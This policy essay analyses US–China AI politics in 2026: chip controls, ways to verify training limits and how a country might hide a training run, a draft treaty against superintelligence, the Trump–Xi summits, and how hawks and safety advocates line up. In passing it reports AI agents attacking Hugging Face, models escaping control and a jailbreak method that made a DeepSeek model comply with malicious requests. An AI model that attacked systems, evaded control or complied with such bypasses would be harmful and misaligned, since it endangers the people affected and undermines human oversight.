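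In November, at least, talks didn't win China any relief from US chip controls. The Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Still, the suspicion that talks could loosen the controls has some basis. Some safety advocates would gladly trade chips for a slowdown that both sides could verify, and a president who wanted a deal might trade them for much less.

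Trump has a simpler objection, that a country in the lead has nothing to gain by sharing. Asked about working with China on AI after the September summit, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). But countries can limit a technology together without sharing it. American inspectors counted Soviet warheads for years without sharing weapon designs. Trump's objection does apply to some verification methods, because an inspector who reads a company's training code could steal it. A good verification system would therefore have to reveal very little beyond whether a country was obeying the rules.

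### How verification would work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the large computing jobs a country declares are what it says they are, and that it isn't running large jobs it hasn't declared. Baker and colleagues define large jobs as those that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so their methods would leave most businesses and university researchers alone.

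The simplest method is to count chips. Inspectors would visit data centres, record every chip and install cameras to make sure that none left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judged that governments could start doing this immediately, as long as they let the inspectors in. Inspectors would follow the chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because very few companies can make advanced chips, whereas a data centre can look like any other large building and engineers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

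Export controls, the policy hawks favour most, would make an agreement easier to verify. Scher and Thiergart point out that the controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments must agree to inspections. This benefit may not last, because controls also give China a reason to build more chip factories of its own, which inspectors would then have to watch too. Scher and Thiergart also note that a large American lead, protected by strong controls and good security, might let Washington manage the danger for a while through domestic rules alone, which would suit hawks who accept such rules.

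A count shows where the chips are but not what they are used for. To find that out, inspectors could ask each data centre for a record of its jobs and check whether those jobs account for the hours its chips were available. A thousand chips provide 24,000 chip-hours a day. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of those hours, too few are left for a forbidden training run.

The owner might lie about the jobs, so inspectors would pick a few and run parts of them again. If a company says that a cluster spent Tuesday answering customers' questions, the same model should give the same answers to the same questions on another machine. If the cluster was really training a new model, the results won't match. But the inspectors would need a computer that both countries trusted not to leak the company's code. Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult.

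They also like a cruder method that doesn't require anyone to see the code. Chips training a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, but a chip answering questions only has to send out text. Inspectors could put, say, 128 chips in a group with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The group could serve customers, but it would be nearly useless in a large training run spread across many groups. Engineers could probably build this with small changes to existing equipment.

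Baker and colleagues describe six more ways to check, which they call layers. Three depend on devices and three on people.

| Method | What it would do | Is it ready? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Make each chip keep a log of its work that the owner can't alter | No | Neither side may trust the other's chip supplier, and owners may have to replace old chips |
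| Network taps | Copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared job | No | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Compare a data centre's physical activity with its declared jobs | No | A cheat might design a fake job that looks right, and inspectors need trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reward and protect staff who report violations | Nearly | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
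| Interviews with staff | Look for contradictions between people's accounts | Nearly | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Yes | An agency may be unable to show its evidence to others |

The devices could in time provide the best evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around them until engineers solve many problems. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate of two to five years for security features inside the chips. The estimate was already more than a year old, but they didn't shorten it because they knew of so little progress since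 then.

Baker and colleagues argue that several imperfect verification methods can be effective in combination. If each of the three methods that rely on people had an independent 30% chance of catching a violation, at least one would succeed 66% of the time. Adding three devices, each with the same independent 30% chance, would raise the figure to 88%.

The doubtful part of that calculation is its assumption that the detection methods are independent. If China put a secret project on a military base and staffed it with a few dozen carefully chosen people, both the interviews and the whistleblower programme would be less effective, and foreign spies might miss the project too. The chance of detection could then be much closer to 30% than to 66%.

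Even a reliable estimate of the chance that China could cheat unnoticed wouldn't settle the argument, because hawks and safety advocates disagree about how dangerous the race is without an agreement. A hawk who thinks America can win the race safely would see a one-in-three chance of undetected cheating as a large new risk with little benefit. A safety advocate who thinks the race itself has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe might accept that risk, especially if a small secret project would move much more slowly than today's open competition.

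Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and give a few actors too much power. A government that can monitor every large data centre could use that ability against companies it dislikes. As one safeguard, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government could switch off another's chips.

### Whether China could hide a training run

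The number of chips a training run needs helps show how hard the run would be to hide. A run of 10^25 operations would use about half of what outside experts think OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Finishing it in 100 days would take about 2,900 H100s, the Nvidia chips that came before the H200. Each H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, or about 3.5 × 10^21 over the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days.

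Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 2,900 would cost about $90 million, a trivial amount for the Chinese government. They would fill about 360 servers and, with cooling, draw roughly 4 megawatts, as much as a few thousand American homes. The whole installation would fit inside an ordinary warehouse or a corner of a large factory, where a satellite would be unlikely to detect it.

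Keeping 2,900 chips out of the count would be harder. If inspectors had a record of every chip in China, they would notice the gap. But smugglers have already brought in more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips, very roughly a million H100s. An inventory that found 99% of a million chips would miss 10,000, enough for three such training runs at once. China also makes its own chips, and foreigners don't have complete records of those.

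Beijing could therefore probably hide a run of this size from satellites and chip counters, at least in the first years of an agreement. A leak would be more likely to expose it. Training a good model takes a skilled team, and the best researchers have colleagues who would notice if they disappeared.

By the same calculation, a much larger run of 10^27 operations would need 290,000 chips, which would cost about $9 billion, and about 400 megawatts of power. Intelligence agencies already look for sites like that, and a builder would struggle to disguise one. An agreement that limited only the largest training runs would therefore be far easier to verify than one that banned medium-sized runs.

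Medium-sized training runs become more dangerous every year because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that took 10^25 operations to train at the start of an agreement would take far fewer within a few years.

| Years into the agreement | Operations needed for the same ability | H100s needed for 100 days | Cost of the chips at 2025 prices |
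|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 2,900 | $90 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 960 | $30 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 320 | $10 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 110 | $3.4 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 36 | $1.1 million |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 12 | $370,000 |

Twelve chips fit in two servers, and inspectors could not find every pair of servers in China or the United States. To keep the same ability out of reach, governments would have to cut the legal limit to a third of its size every year and inspect a growing number of small sites. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer design behind today's language models alone reduced the computing needed about sevenfold. The estimate of threefold a year comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. AI systems now do a good deal of it, so the computing needed could fall faster.

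Inspectors can count chips, but a country that cheats needs fewer of them each year. This is the best version of the claim that software can't be inspected like missiles. An agreement based on chip counts might work well for several years and then gradually fail, unless governments also found a way to slow the research that reduces the number of chips needed.

### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

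Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty meant to deal with this. The institute's researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models.

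The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, a number that 290 H100s could perform in 100 days. That is a very low limit, since DeepSeek used about four times as many operations to train R1. It would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations without asking permission.

Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site. The developer would have to hand over its code and data for review and could use only methods on an approved list. The inspectors couldn't take away any data or storage devices.

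Each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site and list it in a register. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Smaller groups could stay where they were, because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the main limit of 10^24 operations, too long to be useful. Someone could try to connect many small groups, so the treaty also treats chips as a single group if they work together or have fast connections between them.

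To stop better algorithms from eroding these limits, the treaty would ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and spying. If a country broke the treaty, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt its project.

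The research ban is the hardest part to verify. A researcher can think of a better algorithm at home and test it on a few chips, and neither step would show up in a register. The table above suggests that the rest of the treaty would weaken within about five years if the ban failed.

A treaty like this has also become harder to write since 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop AI development before anyone had trained a system that could automate much of AI research. They warned that after that point, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones, which would be far more intrusive. AI systems have since begun to do a substantial share of the research at leading American companies. A secret project could now replace some of its staff with such systems, leaving fewer people for inspectors to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers.

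Hawks would have many reasons to object to the draft even if every check worked. A Chinese inspector could block an American company's training run. The governing council would start with only the United States and China as members, and could make new decisions only if both agreed. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up America's technological lead, could leak sensitive information and currently has no political support. In return, America could block Chinese training runs in the same way and inspect Chinese data centres, which it has no right to do today.

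Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. They suggest starting with transparency and small steps that build confidence, as nuclear arms control did. A more modest agreement could use the same tools with higher limits. For example, two countries that wanted to slow down could cap the size of training runs and raise the cap a little each year. Inspectors would then have to watch only the biggest sites, and a hidden run of 10^25 operations would matter less because much larger runs would be legal.

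### Whether Beijing wants an agreement

Chinese officials have taken the danger more seriously in public this year. Beijing's latest AI safety framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Anthropic researchers' September warnings that AI could escape human control drew attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks.

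On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further by publishing an essay that warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals that conflict with what people want and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

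The essay makes it harder to claim that Beijing doesn't care about loss of control. But it doesn't call for slowing down, and it may express the journal's view rather than a new government policy. Chinese companies don't seem to have taken it as a signal to stop. The LessWrong post reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post argues that Chinese AI companies have started to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If their government thinks the same way, it may agree that AI is dangerous without seeing any need for a limit.

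Some Americans think Beijing could still have good reasons to sign. The Center for American Progress urged Washington to raise pacing in the September talks, and argued that a deal requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. The Soviet and American governments distrusted each other but signed arms-control treaties because each thought the treaties would make it safer. That argument works only if China fears an AI catastrophe, or the cost of the race, more than it fears falling behind for good.

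*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from that last fear. Salib and Goldstein argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want America to be ready to threaten China with "throttling", so that China has a reason to accept a deal that slows both countries.

The plan partly suits hawks, since it relies on pressure. But a threat works only if Beijing believes that Washington would carry it out if China refused to sign and drop it if China signed. If Washington threatened tighter chip controls, for instance, hawks would have to accept a deal that gave up those tighter controls. Beijing could also retaliate. China processes most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, magnets and many weapons, and in 2025 it showed it was willing to restrict exports.

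If Salib is right about what China will refuse, hawks could get a deal only by giving up their main goal of keeping China permanently behind. Pressure might get China to accept a limit, but not one that locks in its defeat. Pressure also wouldn't solve the problem of verification, because a country that signs under pressure has an extra reason to cheat. A deal Washington won this way would need stricter inspections than one both sides wanted.

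### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and agreed to something about AI each time. At their May summit in Beijing, they agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). These would be the first US–China talks on AI since Trump returned to office. Harding said AI wasn't a major subject of the summit, and the specialists who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* afterwards were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

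Some Democrats wanted much more from the September summit in Washington. The day before it began, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 colleagues wrote to Trump, asking him to seek a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use advanced AI, and to consider a mutual pause. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they wanted the governments to discuss technical ways to check compliance and cited the nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union as a model. They added that talks with Beijing shouldn't delay stronger safeguards at home.

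Elizabeth Warren, who signed the letter, is also among the senators who want tight limits on chip sales to China. At about the same time, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking machines. Supporting both an agreement and chip limits is consistent. The United States kept many controls on exports to the Soviet Union while it negotiated arms limits, and an agreement to limit training would be easier to verify if China had fewer chips.

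The summit produced less than the senators had asked for. Trump said he and Xi "didn't spend that much time" on AI. The White House then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, in which officials would discuss risks and benefits. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the title doesn't mean the talks are about superintelligence.) *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that China's State Council confirmed both steps the next day but called them an AI dialogue and an AI channel. The next exchange was due in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

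Neither step requires verification. Each government will know whether the other has turned up for the dialogue. Officials can use the channel to report incidents, but as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, nobody has said publicly which incidents count or what each side has to disclose. If a Chinese or American model escaped from its developer, that country's government could keep quiet without breaking any published rule.

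The channel could still be useful. If an American AI system attacked a Chinese power company without orders, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. The caller wouldn't need to prove much, because both governments would want to avoid a war over an accident. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a similar dialogue, in which officials tell each other how they assess and reduce specific dangers and get in touch between meetings if something urgent happens, but don't negotiate.

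Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump told the other leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails". Only Bessent gave specifics. He said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't launch major military operations by itself.

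The Chinese account was vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but doesn't mention an agreement about military decisions. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden both affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that wasn't a formal agreement either. Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, so it would be an advance if both governments meant it.

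It would also be extremely hard to verify. From outside, a drone strike that an officer approved looks the same as one that a program chose. Even an inspector in the command centre might not be able to tell whether the officer had thought about the decision or simply approved whatever the computer suggested. The agreement therefore rests on trust, like the cyber pledge of 2015. It may hold anyway, because generals in both countries have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons.

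Governments tend to begin with steps like these because they require little, while a slowdown would require far more. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They don't need a treaty to start work on verification. Baker and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to fund research on the missing devices, run trials with willing companies and hire experts to try to defeat the resulting devices. An American laboratory could begin that work without Beijing's permission. Hawks also have a reason to support it, since it would show whether China could beat the inspectors.

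## How far the overlap goes, issue by issue

Hawks and safety advocates could jointly support several policies, including research on verification. Whether they would keep cooperating afterwards depends on each group's reasons for supporting those policies.

An alliance is tactical if the partners want the same policy for different reasons. They would back a particular bill together but split once a question came up that mattered to only one of them.

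An alliance is conditional if the agreement depends on a fact, such as how dangerous AI turns out to be or how far behind China is. The best evidence that an alliance is conditional would be a partner who says in advance what would change their mind, and then changes it when that happens.

The partners in a principled alliance share their main aims. Votes for a bill that serves both sides can't prove that they do, because neither side gives anything up. A hawk could prove it by voting for a safety rule that shrank America's lead, and a safety advocate could prove it by rejecting a safer policy because it helped Beijing.

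By these tests, the alliance over chips is mostly tactical. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* says that even protectionists support the controls, to help American business. But part of the essay's argument depends on how dangerous the models are. It says safety probably didn't require limits on China's frontier models, because the models of the time seemed well below the dangerous level. This is one reason it suggests letting Chinese companies rent computing power under supervision. Since then, a Chinese open-weight model has roughly matched Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. Anyone who accepted the essay's reasoning now has more reason to side with the hawks, who wanted to stop the renting too.

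### Where ten people and groups stand

The table gives a position only where a bill, campaign or public statement supports it. It leaves out the Senate's 99–1 vote on the state-law moratorium, because nearly every senator was on the same side. A blank cell means there is no clear position to report, and isn't evidence of opposition.

| | Tight chip controls | Binding oversight at home | Gulf chip sales | Overriding state safety laws | American open weights | Government AGI project | Slowing or stopping frontier AI | AI limits agreed with China |
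|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim Banks, security hawk | For: AI OVERWATCH Act | | | | | | | |
| John Moolenaar, security hawk | For: Chip Security Act | | | | For: 2026 House report | | | |
| Josh Hawley, hawk and populist | For: 2023 framework | For: 2025 testing bill | | Against the moratorium | | | | |
| Steve Bannon, populist | | | | Against the moratorium | | | For: signed 2025 Statement | |
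| Elizabeth Warren, Democrat | For | For: September 2026 letter | Critical of July 2026 rule | | | | Asked Trump to consider a mutual pause | For: same letter |
| David Sacks, export promotion | Against | Against: prefers company promises | For | For | | Against nationalisation | | |
| Anthropic | For: May 2026 paper | For: June 2026 proposal | | Only if federal law is at least as strict | | | For slowing, against stopping | For, with chip controls kept |
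| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | For: Chip Security Act | For: September 2026 letter | | Against: same letter | | | | |
| Future of Life Institute | | For: September 2026 letter | | Against: same letter | | | For: organised 2025 Statement | |
| AI Futures Project | Unsure | | | | | | For: Plan A | For: Plan A |

Tight chip controls have more support than any other policy in the table. Six of the ten support them, including members of both parties, an AI company and a safety group. The two security hawks, Banks and Moolenaar, have almost no recorded position on anything else. That is consistent with a tactical alliance, but it may also be that they haven't yet had to take a position on the other policies.

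Sacks disagrees with the safety groups on every issue where both have taken a position, and with the security hawks on chips. On this evidence, the safety advocates' clearest opponents are the people who want to sell more chips. The pattern would be less clear with a different choice of people. Ted Cruz, for example, is a longtime critic of Beijing who led the campaign for the moratorium.

The populists agree with the safety groups more than the security hawks do. Hawley and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund agree on three disputes, and Bannon and the Future of Life Institute agree on two. Some left-wing populists go further still. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have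 in Common* (Janssen, 2026) calls the two men strange bedfellows. The alliance between populists and safety groups is also partly tactical, since many populists care more about jobs and technology companies' power than about loss of control.

### Politicians who want both

On 6 December Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who used to work for the CIA, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models. She also wanted to stop building new data centres and stop selling powerful chips to China. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that she presented all of this as a matter of national security. She proposed a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946.

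Most hawks would reject this package, because the pause would stop American companies long before a chip ban slowed China. Halting data centres would also reduce the advantage in computing power that a chip ban is meant to protect. Slotkin is willing to accept these drawbacks, which would be evidence of shared aims if she had said so in a bill instead of an interview.

Other Democrats want both but ask for less. Mark Warner of Virginia argued that America can strengthen AI safety without losing the race to China, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants to race China but regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and aeroplanes. He also doubts that AI needs "unlimited" self-improvement, according to Gioino's *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (2026).

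Democrats have found it easy to hold both views in opposition, because they could attack Trump for selling chips to China and for rejecting regulation. From January they will control Congress and have to decide how much of the US lead over China to give up for a safety law. Hawley is the main Republican example of someone who holds both views, and his testing bill would impose real costs on American companies.

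### Anthropic's case for a lead and for rules

Anthropic has made the fullest argument for pursuing both aims, in two documents from the early summer of 2026. The hawkish one, *2028* (2026), the May paper with the two scenarios, argues that closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a 12-to-24-month lead over China.

The paper also argues for that lead on safety grounds. If Chinese labs are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models with less testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. The paper adds that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results by 2025. When CAISI tried a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

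That June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out the domestic rules he wanted. It compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which have to pass technical inspections. Outside testers would check each powerful model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, or withdraw one already in use.

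The accompanying proposal would cover few companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic's October draft bill would have given officials less power to block models.

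In the same June essay, Amodei called the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills a good first step. He wanted democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards.

Critics say arguments like these feed the race. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never shows how a better model would let China dominate other countries. Winning a war also takes factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers. Like Paul Triolo, Bauschard warns that a huge American lead could provoke Beijing into moving against Taiwan.

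Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control but assuming, when he writes about China, that it will obey the Chinese government. This charge is weaker, because a person can consistently fear both outcomes. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects would risk misalignment and that, even if they avoided it, China could dominate democracies militarily.

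Anthropic's best reply to the main charge is that a close race is dangerous, so a longer lead makes everyone safer. The May paper also denies that the contest ends with one side winning for good. The reply is reasonable for American companies, which can be more cautious when China is far behind. But it doesn't adequately address Beijing's reaction, because in the paper's better scenario the American lead keeps growing, which is what Bauschard expects to alarm China.

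A longer lead over China also doesn't reduce the rivalry between American AI companies. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a subcommittee chaired by Hawley that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing each other to superintelligence. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that AI would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028.

In May, Anthropic wanted a lead about as long as the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. The company wanted the lead so that democracies could set the rules for AI. By September, Amodei wanted to use it for a slowdown, and many hawks disagree with him about that. But he wouldn't slow down by more than the lead, or give up chip controls in exchange for a deal with Beijing.

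That makes his position more conditional than principled. In June he wrote that governments might need stricter measures if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes. Three months later, after a swarm of AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, he asked for such measures. Some conservatives see a commercial motive instead. In *Does Anthropic 'Own the Senate'?*, Becker (2026) questioned Anthropic's influence on chip-export policy, and the company does compete with the Chinese labs that the controls hold back.

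### Who changed their minds in 2026

If the hawks' side of the alliance were conditional, the summer's incidents should have made more of them worry about loss of control. The senators who lead the fight over chips show little sign of that. At a hearing in June, Banks said that no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI, while Tim Scott spoke of cyber security and China's technological edge. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes neither of them on loss of control. Hawley does worry about it, but he had already proposed testing for it in 2025.

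Some other Republicans have moved a little towards the safety advocates. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). This is a real step, because a kill switch addresses loss of control no matter who built the model. It is also an easy step to take, because a kill switch doesn't slow AI developers unless someone uses it.

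Trump's remarks on AI changed a good deal between September and November. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that in September he attacked executives who were asking for regulation. He called efforts to restrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Yet before Xi's visit that month, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) points out how odd it looked for an American president to side with Beijing against restraint. In November, after meeting Xi again, Trump said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", a remark jacquesthibs used as a title, but he hasn't turned it into policy.

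The clearest changes were among safety advocates. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that a pause would help America's adversaries, but in 2026 he asked for a slowdown. He then disagreed with the hawks about speed, though he still agreed with them about chips. The AI Futures Project has moved further from the hawks. It wants a deal with China and worries that a stronger American position could make one less likely.

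### What the midterms showed

Two networks of political groups spent heavily in the 2026 elections to influence AI policy. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The group makes the race argument in its mission statement, opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

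Public First wants stronger AI safeguards and has tried to win support in both parties. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it, and it has separate arms for each party's candidates. Anthropic had given it $20 million by February (Axios, *The AI influence network's power players*, 2026) and a total of $40 million by November (Gage, *The AI factions*, 2026). In July, it began a $15 million project to persuade conservatives to support AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026).

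The industry's side spent less on the races. Gage counts $27.9 million from pro-industry groups and $44.4 million from safety groups and left-wing populists, for a total of $72.3 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a total of $79 million from another tracker and reports that Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end.

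CNBC reported that 25 of the first 28 candidates Leading the Future backed won their primaries. The group also spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost a Democratic primary for Congress even though Public First spent about $15 million to help him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. But in November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage counts, including a South Carolina Senate race in which it had spent $4.8 million.

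The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's safety bills, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. The exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a security hawk who had joined Chris Coons in warning that Beijing wanted looser chip controls. One win is not enough to show that backing security hawks works better than backing populists.

The effect of the money is also hard to separate from that of a Democratic landslide, in which the party gained more than 40 House seats. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Data centres seem to have mattered most. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local measures, and Chow (2026), in *How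 AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about them with helping Democrats. Voters who object to a local data centre may have no opinion about superintelligence or Nvidia's sales to China.

The results do change whose votes safety advocates need. Hashim expected Democrats to hold perhaps 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. Four Republicans could then be enough to pass a strong safety law, if Trump signed it. Those Republicans wouldn't have to share the safety advocates' aims, and Hawley is an obvious one to ask.

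Other Republicans may prefer a weaker law. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Sean Spicer (2026), Trump's first press secretary, urged the party to write Trump's September accord with the AI companies into law before the 2028 election. His advice suggests that some Trump loyalists now see AI safety as an issue Republicans have to win. The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so a hawk could vote for it without giving up any of the US lead.
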